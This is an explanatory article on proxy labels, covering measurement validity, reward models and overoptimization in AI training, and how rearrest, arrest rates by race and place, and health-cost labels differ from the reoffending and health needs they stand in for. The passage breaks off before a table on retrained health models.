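# Proxy labels in AI reward data: how far they fall from what they are meant to measure

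## What is a proxy label, and what does it mean for it to miss its target?

A proxy label is a recorded outcome or judgment that stands in for something harder to observe, called the target construct. Developers train machine-learning systems on proxy labels, and evaluators use them to decide whether a system works. Both would measure the target construct instead if they could. A system trained on proxy labels learns whatever they record, and the labels alone do not reveal where that differs from the target.

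American judges who want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime can consult computed risk scores. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) points out that the documentation of COMPAS, a commercial scoring tool, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." This label misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests that involve no crime. Chatbot developers want to know how helpful a model's replies are, so they ask people to rate them, for instance with a score out of 100. Each label records the number one person entered on one occasion. When a language model writes code, the label often records that the program returned the expected results on a suite of tests. The programmer wants code that meets its whole specification, but a test suite checks only a subset of the requirements, as Wahi observes in *Optimizing the Score,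 Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

### Constructs and their measurements

Social scientists have worked on this problem for much longer than computer scientists have, and Jacobs and Wallach brought social science's vocabulary for it into computer science. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or risk of recidivism, so researchers have to infer it from things they can observe. The step from the construct to those observable things is called its operationalization, and it always rests on assumptions. Even someone who uses a label unchanged is assuming that the label equals the construct.

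Their example of teacher effectiveness shows most of what can go wrong. Many US school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which are based on changes in pupils' test scores. One widely used model, EVAAS, treats a pupil's score as the state or district average plus the effects of the pupil's present and past teachers, each weighted by that teacher's share of the teaching time. Effectiveness is the construct, and this equation and the test scores used in it are the operationalization.

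A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar outputs, especially when someone repeats the measurement later. A respected New York City teacher with over 26 years of experience received a value-added score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A construct can change between measurements, but hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year.

Validity is whether the measurement is right. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. A jump from 6 to 96 fails on face validity, which is whether the numbers look plausible. Content validity requires the operationalization to cover the whole construct and nothing else, and test scores leave out much of teaching. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures already shown to be sound, and it was lacking when a fifth-grade teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal,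 her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Discriminant validity fails when the measure picks up some other construct. EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils and more pupils from poorer families, which Jacobs and Wallach think is far more likely to reflect social inequality than good teachers avoiding those schools. (They discuss this finding under consequences, but it bears on discriminant validity just as much.) Predictive validity is how well the measure predicts related facts that were not used to construct it, and hypothesis validity is whether it supports what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct. Scores that swing by ninety points probably have little of either.

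The remaining aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens once people act on the scores. Districts used them to decide who kept their jobs. Schools then manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. A score from a class drilled for the test is different evidence from the same score in a class whose teacher has no stake in the result, even though both are measured the same way.

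A measure can be reliable without being valid. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, tie random error to reliability and systematic error to validity, and a measure can have no random error but a lot of systematic error. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), but the answers will concern a different construct from the intended one. Agreement between measures is also limited evidence of validity, because the measures may share the same error. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably correlate well with those of any other tool that also counts arrests. Chehbouni and colleagues raise the same worry about language models used as judges, which researchers validate by their correlation with human ratings that may not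 be valid themselves.

### Four sources of the gap

**Someone records the wrong thing.** US health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and many choose the patients with a model that predicts future cost, which is easy to find in billing records. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model picked for enrollment were Black. The problem would remain even if every bill were accurate. For this reason, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, want evaluators to write down an explicit definition of the concept before they build any instrument. People can then debate the definition separately from how well the instrument fits it. They think machine-learning researchers tend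 to go straight from a vague idea to a benchmark, so people can argue about "helpfulness" or "reasoning" only by arguing about the scoring code.

**Someone records the right thing with error.** Jacobs and Wallach write a single measurement of a person's height as ĥ = h + ε, where h is the true height and ε is the error. If the errors average zero, the average of many ruler measurements will converge on h. Heights reported on dating websites will not, because both men and women overstate them, and men do so more often and by more. Label bias consists of errors like these, which vary with features of the case or with the true value, and collecting more labels of the same sort does not remove it. Chatbot ratings contain both kinds of error, and some may not reflect any preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in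 return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They think it more likely that the annotator had no preference to measure than that the ratings were very noisy measurements of one. If so, the average of the three ratings doesn't estimate anything.

**Some cases get no label.** A defendant whom the judge keeps in jail has almost no chance to reoffend, so the data don't show what that person would have done if released. Likewise, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses both examples of what are usually called selective labels. A model's accuracy is then measured only on the people whom earlier decision-makers released or approved, who may differ from everyone else in ways the data don't show. Preference data have a milder version of this problem, because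 developers often discard the items on which annotators disagree most.

**A model fitted to the labels adds its own error.** *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits building a predictor into a measurement step, which links the target to the label, and a prediction step, which links the available information to the label. Developers can check the prediction step on held-out data, but not the measurement step, because the target is not in the data. High accuracy on held-out labels is therefore evidence about the prediction step only. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. The remaining concerns come mostly from the label. A court's risk score has the model's added error because it is a prediction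 of the label, whereas a test suite's verdict is the label itself.

### From labels to rewards

Recidivism tools only predict their label, but developers train language models to produce outputs that score well. In this setting, a model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible output for each input.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. No human judges the replies in this last step, and Lambert describes reward models as proxies for the true objective.

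A reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single number. Its training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) sets out the usual objective, the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −average of log σ( r(preferred reply) − r(other reply) )

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by pushing the preferred reply's score above the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary.

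A grader is an automatic procedure that scores outputs. It can be a test suite, a program that compares a final answer with a stored one, or a language model acting as a judge. Some judges use a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria to check one by one. A grader that supplies the reward during training is also called a verifier. Lambert describes this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a newer part of how developers finish training a language model, alongside RLHF.

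### The proxy gap

The size of the miss now has a natural definition. For a policy π,

g(π) = average proxy score under π − average target value under π

Wahi calls this the signed proxy gap. A positive value means the proxy overrates the policy. The same subtraction works for a fixed set of cases with no policy, such as last year's defendants. If a test suite passes 70 of 100 programs and only 55 are correct, the gap is 0.15. Because the gap is a difference of averages, opposite errors cancel. The same 0.15 could come from 15 false passes alone, or from 25 false passes and 10 false failures.

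The subtraction makes sense only when both quantities are on the same scale, as pass rates and rates of correctness are. To compare a reward model's score of 3.7 with a 0.6 chance that the reply is right, an analyst must first map the scores onto the target's scale. Otherwise the gap could take any value, because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Wahi also suggests reporting g(π) − g(π₀), where π₀ is the policy before optimization. This removes any initial offset but does not fix mismatched units, and Wahi recommends reporting the two averages with it in any case.

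A large gap can be harmless. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus a constant c. The gap is then c for every policy, yet the proxy ranks all outputs exactly as the target does, and anyone who picks the output with the highest proxy score also picks the best one. Compare two proxies for the same four items:

| Item | Target | Proxy with an error of level | Proxy with an error of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
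| A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The ranking proxy has a smaller gap than the level proxy over all four items (zero against 0.15), but it is worse for picking the best item. Its top-scoring item is A, the worst of the four, where its gap is 0.70. The level proxy's top-scoring item is D, the best of the four.

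Errors in a score's overall level matter when a rule compares the score with a fixed threshold, which Liu and colleagues describe as a pervasive way of turning predictions into decisions. If a court releases defendants who score below 0.50 and every risk score is 0.15 too high, a defendant whose true risk is 0.40 scores 0.55 and stays in jail, even if the scores rank all defendants correctly. Which kind of error matters therefore depends on how people use the score.

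Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize against a proxy. It draws n outputs from a model, scores them with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Suppose a model produces each of the four items with equal probability, and n = 4. Selecting with the level proxy raises the average target value from 0.50 to 0.72, and the proxy's gap stays at 0.15. Selecting with the ranking proxy raises the average proxy score from 0.50 to 0.79 but lowers the average target value to 0.38. Researchers call it overoptimization when the proxy score keeps rising while the target value falls. When this happens with real proxies depends on where their errors lie.

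KL divergence measures how far optimization has moved a policy from its starting point. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the old one rarely produced. For best-of-n it can be at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound Wahi takes from earlier work, which is 0.64 for n = 4. The divergence doesn't show whether the outputs have improved. In the four-item example it is 0.59 under either proxy, although one proxy made the outputs better and the other made them worse.

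## How far is rearrest from reoffending?

In their survey of bias in criminal risk tools, Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) say the tools are meant to evaluate the "likelihood of reoffending". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in courts in *Man and Machine* and found that studies test the tools against a different outcome, usually rearrest or a new conviction. How much this difference matters depends on what has to happen between a crime and an arrest record.

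### From an offense to an arrest

An offense produces a rearrest label only if it leads to an arrest. Someone has to notice the offense, and a victim or witness has to report it unless the police come across it themselves. The police then have to record it, investigate it, identify a suspect and make the arrest.

Drug possession has no victim to call the police, so arrests for it depend heavily on where officers look. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offenses, which police often find on their own initiative.

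For crimes with a victim, the National Crime Victimization Survey provides a separate source by asking a large sample of US residents what crimes they have suffered and whether the police heard about them. In 2024 the police heard about 73% of robberies but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. Many reported crimes go unsolved. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives a clearance rate of 47.4% for reported violent crimes and 17.4% for reported property crimes. Police can also clear a crime without an arrest, by "exceptional means", when they know who did it but something outside their control prevents an arrest, such as the suspect's death or the victim's refusal to cooperate.

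The share of offenses reported times the share of recorded incidents that led to an arrest gives a rough idea of how much the label misses. The arrest shares below come from the police records of 16 states that Fogliato and colleagues studied.

| Offense | Reported to police, 2024 | Arrest, if recorded, 2007–2016 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | 24% | 24% | 6% |
| Robbery | 73% | 24% | 18% |
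| Aggravated assault | 69% | 50% | 35% |
| Simple assault | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The two columns cover different years and places, and the survey's category of rape includes other sexual assaults. Police also don't record every offense they hear about. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) puts violent crime other than simple assault at 8.9 per 1,000 people in 2024, with 5.3 reported to police and 3.7 in police records. The crimes in police records aren't simply a subset of those in the survey, because police records include homicides and crimes against young children, which the survey leaves out. In 2020 the police recorded more violent crime than survey respondents said was reported to them. Still, even if the true figures were a third higher than the products in the table, fewer than half of the offenses of each type would lead to an arrest.

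A rearrest label describes a person, though, who may commit several offenses. If each offense carries an independent chance p of arrest, someone who commits k offenses has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of at least one arrest. With p = 0.2, that is 20% for one offense and 67% for five. The label therefore partly reflects how often people offend. Independence is a strong assumption. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group who commit more than 100 crimes a year with a low chance of arrest for each.

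Rearrest can also overcount reoffending, because police sometimes arrest people who did not commit the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of the total even for the most serious offenses, but they could not identify these cases in their data. A stricter label removes some of them. For RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) counts a released inmate as a recidivist only if the person returns to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. This label excludes arrests that end in acquittal, but also real offenses that end in a fine.

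The chance of arrest also changes over time. The US arrest rate fell 30% from 2019 to 2024, and the rate for drug offenses roughly halved, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America*. Over the same years, the rate of violent crime excluding simple assault, as measured by survey, rose from 7.3 to 8.9 per 1,000. The two trends are not strictly comparable because the arrest figure covers all offenses. But a developer who saw only the arrest data could conclude that people were reoffending less.

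### Two groups with the same rate of reoffending

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants from each of two groups, and 40 in each group reoffend within two years. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and 30% of those in group B, and nobody else. The labels show a recidivism rate of 20% in A and 12% in B. The proxy gap is −0.20 in A and −0.28 in B.

A score is calibrated to rearrest if police rearrest 20% of the people who score 20%, and likewise for every other score. A tool that has data on each person's group, or on something that stands in for it such as a postcode, can achieve this by giving everyone in A a score of 20% and everyone in B a score of 12%. No comparison with the rearrest labels will reveal a problem. But as an estimate of reoffending, the score is too low by a factor of two in A and by a factor of more than three in B. A court that detained everyone above 15%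 would jail all of A and release all of B, even though A's members are no riskier.

If the tool cannot tell the groups apart, everyone gets 16%, which is still far too low but gives people with equal risk the same score. Tested against rearrest, however, this score looks biased, because it is too low for A and too high for B. An analyst who corrected the apparent bias would end up with 20% and 12% again. Fogliato and colleagues warn that developers who use only rearrest data to reduce a tool's bias may increase its bias as a predictor of reoffending.

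Wrongful arrests make the gap harder to interpret. If police also arrest 5% of the people who did not reoffend, which is three people in each group, the rearrest rates rise to 23% and 15%. Both rates are now closer to the true 40%, even though three more people in each group are labeled incorrectly.

If there were no wrongful arrests, anyone who knew the arrest shares could divide 20% by 0.5 and 12% by 0.3 to get the correct reoffending rate, 40% in both cases. Arrest records do not contain those shares, so Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) have to estimate the unobserved offenses to quantify the bias.

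### Defendants with no outcome

Everyone in that example was released. Real judges detain some defendants, and no one can observe whether those defendants would have been rearrested if released. This is the problem of selective labels. The simplest remedy is to assume that detained defendants would have had the same rearrest rate as released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. That works only if judges base their decisions on those characteristics alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of what a judge may see and the data may lack. If judges detain people partly because of such things, a detained and a released defendant with identical records may have quite different risks of rearrest.

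Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a better approach, which Kleinberg and colleagues used in a 2018 study of bail. Courts in their data assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. For example, a strict judge might release 60 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom are later arrested, while a lenient judge releases 80 of a comparable 100, 26 of whom are later arrested. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the extra 20 people account for the extra 8 arrests. Their arrest rate is 40%, compared with 30% for the other 60, so assuming they had the same rate would have understated their risk.

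The rearrest labels are still missing for the 20 defendants whom even the lenient judge jails. Kleinberg and colleagues used simulations to test several assumptions about such people. The method fills in only missing labels, so it can show how often police would have rearrested the extra 20 defendants, but not how often those defendants would have committed a crime.

### Violent arrests in 16 states

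Researchers who accept that drug arrests are a poor measure of offending often use arrests for violent crime instead, where police have less discretion. Fogliato and colleagues tested this measure on incidents that police agencies reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They used data from the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through the FBI's incident-level system in 2014, and kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. After they dropped incidents that police had cleared by exceptional means, about 3.5 million remained.

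| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Differences in arrest rates between offenses are large enough on their own to distort a risk score. A tool that predicts rearrest for any violent crime will tend to give a lower score to someone likely to commit rape than to someone equally likely to commit assault, because police arrest a smaller share of rapists.

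Police arrested White offenders at higher rates than Black offenders for every offense, and at much higher rates for robbery and assault, which is the opposite of what many critics of risk tools would expect. Much of this gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate reduced the statewide rate for Black offenders and barely changed the rate for White offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. Across the states, the arrest rate for simple assault ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in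 Vermont.

These are close to the arrest shares of groups A and B. A tool trained on Tennessee data would rate people like those in Memphis as safer than people like those in Nashville, to the extent that its inputs could distinguish them.

Fogliato and colleagues discuss two possible reasons why police make fewer arrests where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, a hypothesis known as benign neglect. Or residents who distrust the police, often after long experience of over-policing, may be less willing to help them. The first explanation fits the finding that the arrest rate for simple assault was lowest when offender and victim were both Black (42%) and highest when both were White (58%). The data provide little evidence for or against the second. Police cleared similar shares of cases as "victim refused to cooperate"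 whatever the race of those involved, but that category covers only cases in which police had already identified the offender.

Some of the variation may come from incomplete reporting. If certain agencies don't submit incidents that lead to no arrest, their arrest rates will look too high. Laws that require an arrest for domestic violence may also explain some of the differences between states.

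Fogliato and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression for each offense to see whether the racial difference persisted among similar incidents. They controlled for the ages and sexes of offender and victim, their relationship, weapons, time of day, features of the police agency, and the state. For robbery, the coefficient for White offenders was 0.24, which means about 27% higher odds of arrest. By comparison, robbing a stranger more than halved the odds. The coefficients for aggravated and simple assault were 0.03 and 0.04, which are close to zero but statistically significant in samples this large. For rape and murder, the coefficients were not significant at the study's 1% threshold.

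Even these modest numbers were unstable. If a regression has the right form, its coefficients should stay about the same whichever incidents dominate the sample, but when Fogliato and colleagues refitted the model on subsets of the data, the race coefficient changed. It was typically positive when the victim was White, but weaker or even negative when the victim was Black. For assaults, it was positive in agencies with a mixed population of offenders and near zero or negative where most offenders were of one race. They conclude that no single number describes the effect of race on arrest, and that earlier studies with similar models probably reported figures that depended on their samples. A 2019 study they cite, by Lantz and Wenger, found a lower chance of arrest for Black offenders overall but a slightly higher one when Black and White people had committed the same crime together.

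### Is violent arrest nearly unbiased?

Some criminologists would reply that none of this makes arrest for violent crime a racially biased measure, at least nationally. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared the people police arrested with the offenders victims described in the national survey. It counts rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault as serious violent crimes.

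| 2018 | Share of all offenders | Share of offenders in reported incidents | Share of arrestees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfatal violence, White | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| All nonfatal violence, Black | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Serious violence, White | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Serious violence, Black | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |

For serious violence, Beck found no statistically significant difference between Black or White people's share of offenders and their share of arrestees. This is good evidence against a large national bias between these two groups. The finding doesn't extend to Hispanic people, who made up 21% of arrestees but 16% of offenders, though victims may not always have recognized an offender as Hispanic.

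The result is weaker for violence as a whole. Dividing each group's share of arrestees by its share of all offenders gives 1.14 for Black people and 0.88 for White people, so there were about 30% more arrests per Black offender. The difference disappears when the calculation includes only reported incidents. It therefore seems to arise when people decide whether to call the police, a stage that police records like those of Fogliato and colleagues cannot show. The comparison based on all offenders is the relevant one here, because a tool meant to predict reoffending should also count crimes that nobody reported.

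The survey is also only a reference label. It relies on victims' perceptions, and in 14% of violent incidents victims did not give the offender's race or ethnicity. Its results also depend on the questionnaire. In *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, Truman and Tapp (2026) put the 2024 rate of violent crime other than simple assault at 9.9 per 1,000 using a redesigned questionnaire. The old questionnaire gave 8.9. The difference is within sampling error, but Truman and Tapp warn against comparing the two series.

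The bigger problem for the contrary case is that it relies on national averages. Within both Memphis and Nashville, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but an assault was twice as likely to lead to an arrest in Nashville as in Memphis. An arrest measure could match the racial make-up of offenders perfectly and still be badly wrong about people in particular places or people who commit particular crimes. Risk scores are supposed to distinguish between individuals, so Beck's evidence does not justify treating violent rearrest as if it were reoffending.

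### Scoring the tools against rearrest

Most published figures on how well risk tools work are based on arrests or convictions. The usual one is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. They add that validation studies rarely discuss distortions in how outcomes are recorded. They put more trust in results for outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear in court, though missing a court date is not the same as committing a new crime.

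Tests for racial bias have the same weakness. Two people with the same arrest record may have offended at very different rates. Yet evaluators often declare a rearrest tool objective because it makes the same prediction for two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) find an extensive literature on racial differences in how well arrest measures crime, but most tests of algorithmic bias still treat arrest as an unbiased measure. They describe several ways biased arrest records could bias a tool, including through inputs such as prior arrests. Little research has tried to measure how much bias results.

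In the best-known argument about a risk tool, both sides used the same rearrest labels to measure reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants with no recorded recidivism over two years were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been rated higher-risk. Defenders of COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same chance of recidivism for both races. Later work proved that when recorded recidivism rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both sides' standards of fairness.

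In the two-group example, 20 of the 80 people in group A with no rearrest did reoffend, as did 28 of the 88 in group B. If the tool had rated one of these 48 people high-risk, ProPublica's method would have counted that person as a false positive, even though they committed another crime. The defenders' method would have counted the same person as evidence that a high score overstates risk. With errors like these in the labels, neither calculation can establish whether COMPAS is fair as a predictor of crime.

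*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) builds on this point. Critics say that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics measure accuracy against rearrest, so a constraint that lowers measured accuracy could still improve predictions of actual crime. Whether it does depends on the direction of the label's errors. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. That is hard to reconcile with the victim survey for violent crime, in which victims identified 29% of violent offenders as Black, while Black people were 13% of the country's residents. If rearrest overstates Black defendants' drug offending but understates their share of robberies known to police, a correction that helps with one label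 could make the other worse.

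## Why can a better predictor of the label be a worse predictor of the target?

In the two-group example, a tool that knew each defendant's group predicted rearrest better than one that didn't, but it gave different scores to people who were equally likely to reoffend. The tool used accurate information about the police as if it were information about the defendants.

Extra data can make a model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the target, though developers often assume that it can only improve a prediction or make no difference. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when extra data makes predictions of the target worse.

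### When to leave a feature out

Suppose a developer has some features X, such as age and prior arrests, and is thinking of adding another, Z, such as neighborhood. Let L be the label and T the target. With enough data, a good model gives each person the average label among people with the same features. Call this score s(X) without the new feature and s(X, Z) with it. The theorem gives the exact change in mean squared error against the target when the developer adds Z:

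error of s(X, Z) − error of s(X) = G − 2C

G is the amount by which Z reduces the squared error against the label, which is never negative. C is the average covariance between s(X, Z) and T among people with the same X. It is positive if the people whose scores Z raises tend to have higher target values. If C is zero or negative, adding Z increases the squared error against the target by at least G, so this minimum increase is larger for features that help more with the label.

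The proof starts by expanding the squares. Among people with the same X, the new scores average to the old score, so adding Z only spreads them around it. This spread adds its variance, G, to the error, but also subtracts 2C to the extent that it follows real differences in the target. When the label is the target, C equals G and the error falls by G, which is why the usual advice works for accurate labels.

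A corollary covers scores that are linear in Z, so that s(X, Z) = f(X) + cZ. The coefficient c has the same sign as the covariance of Z with the label, given X, and C is c times the covariance of Z with the target, given X. If the two covariances have opposite signs, C is negative and the developer should leave Z out. The developer should also leave Z out if it has no covariance with the target.

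Z does harm whenever its covariances with the label and the target have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when they have the same sign. If Z is coded so that its covariance with the label is positive, rearranging the formula shows that Z does harm whenever its covariance with the target is less than half its covariance with the label. A developer can calculate the covariance with the label from the data, but has to assume the covariance with the target unless they have some measurement of the target.

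### Two people with one arrest each

Suppose two people each had one arrest last year. One lives where police make an arrest for half of all offenses, and the other lives where they do so for a tenth. In both places people commit two offenses a year on average, though some commit many more than others. (For the arithmetic, let individual rates follow an exponential distribution, and let each person offend at random at a steady rate.)

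A single arrest is weaker evidence of frequent offending where police catch half of all offenses than where they catch fewer. The best estimate for next year is 2.0 offenses by the person in the heavily policed area and 3.3 by the person in the other area, but the expected numbers of arrests are 1.0 and 0.33. A model given only arrest records assigns both people the same score. If the developer adds neighborhood as an input, the person who will probably offend less gets a score three times as high.

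Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated a similar case with five quantities, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1: the level of policing in a person's neighborhood, and the person's behavior and arrests in each of two periods. Arrests equal 0.4 times policing plus 0.4 times behavior, plus noise. A parameter β sets how strongly neighborhood is related to behavior. When β is 0, past and future behavior have a correlation of 0.4. The formulas in their 2023 preprint make it possible to calculate the results for that case exactly:

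| Score | Weight on past arrests | Weight on policing | Squared error, future arrests | Squared error, future behavior | Correlation with future behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on arrests, without neighborhood | 0.22 | none | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Trained on arrests, with neighborhood | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.14 | 0.03 |
| Best possible for behavior | 0.19 | −0.08 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

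Using neighborhood makes the model clearly better at predicting arrests but nearly useless for predicting behavior. Its error on behavior is 1.14, worse than the 1.00 from giving everyone the average score. The best possible score for behavior gives neighborhood a small negative weight, for the same reason as in the example of the two arrests, but training on arrests gives it a large positive weight.

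As β rises, living in a heavily policed area becomes a real sign of offending, and neighborhood eventually becomes worth including. With these settings, the two covariances have opposite signs only while β is below about 0.09, but the model without neighborhood has the smaller error until β reaches about 0.38. Some of this advantage is only a matter of scale. The two models correlate equally well with behavior when β is about 0.28, because correlation ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall.

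Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then turned to 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area. The rearrests they trained on were real. The reoffending they tested against was not, because nobody had recorded it. They simulated it by giving each person a probability of reoffending:

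log-odds = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (1 if the arrest was in a high-policing area)

For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, this gives 43% outside the high-policing areas and, if ρ is −0.5, 31% inside them. The model without location had the higher AUC whenever ρ was negative, but the model with location did once ρ was sufficiently positive.

This exercise shows how much the result depends on ρ, but it gives no evidence about ρ's true value. The other coefficients roughly match a regression of future arrests on age and past arrests, so even the simulated target depends partly on the label. A high-policing area is also ambiguously defined as a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests, which could mean more police, more crime or both. If such districts do have more crime, ρ could well be positive. A developer who leaves location out of a real tool is assuming that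 ρ is not positive, or only slightly so.

### Errors that do no such harm

Some bad labels don't cause this problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that if the label equals the target plus noise that is independent of all the features, adding a feature never increases the expected error against the target. In that case, the best prediction of the label is the best prediction of the target plus a constant, so any change that improves predictions of the label also improves predictions of the target.

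Missed arrests aren't noise of this kind, because only people who offend can escape arrest for an offense. But they would be almost as harmless if police caught the same share of reoffenders everywhere and arrested nobody else. If that share were 30%, every score would be 30% of what it should be, but the ranking would be right and adding a feature would still reduce the error. The harm comes from variation in that share, like the large differences in arrest rates between Memphis and Nashville.

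If developers know how the share varies, they can do better than dropping the feature. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, treat the target as unobserved and model how it produces the label. In the policing simulation, their method predicted better than both models trained on arrests and came close to a regression trained on the true behavior. However, they had supplied it with good estimates of two parameters that arrest data cannot determine, including β, which a developer would also need to know to apply the exclusion rule. When they supplied wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong β also brought back errors that varied with neighborhood.

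Their second example is more convincing because it has real data on the target. A US health survey asks people whether they have ever been diagnosed with diabetes and also measures their blood sugar. An estimated 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status made the predictions worse, particularly for uninsured people. Mikhaeil and colleagues used the published estimates to set a higher severity threshold for diagnosis among the uninsured. Their predictions then closely matched those of a model trained on the blood sugar results. They doubt that anyone could do the same for crime, because they think its relationship with policing is virtually impossible to quantify.

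### Health costs and health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study with data on both the label and the target. It examines the model that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, using the model's scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

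The model did not use race, and it was good at its official task of predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing the scores with costs would therefore have shown almost no racial bias.

The result was very different when the scores were compared with health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anemia than White patients with the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate their needs. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program that replaced healthier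 White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, the Black share of automatic enrollment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same features (again without race), changing only the label. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

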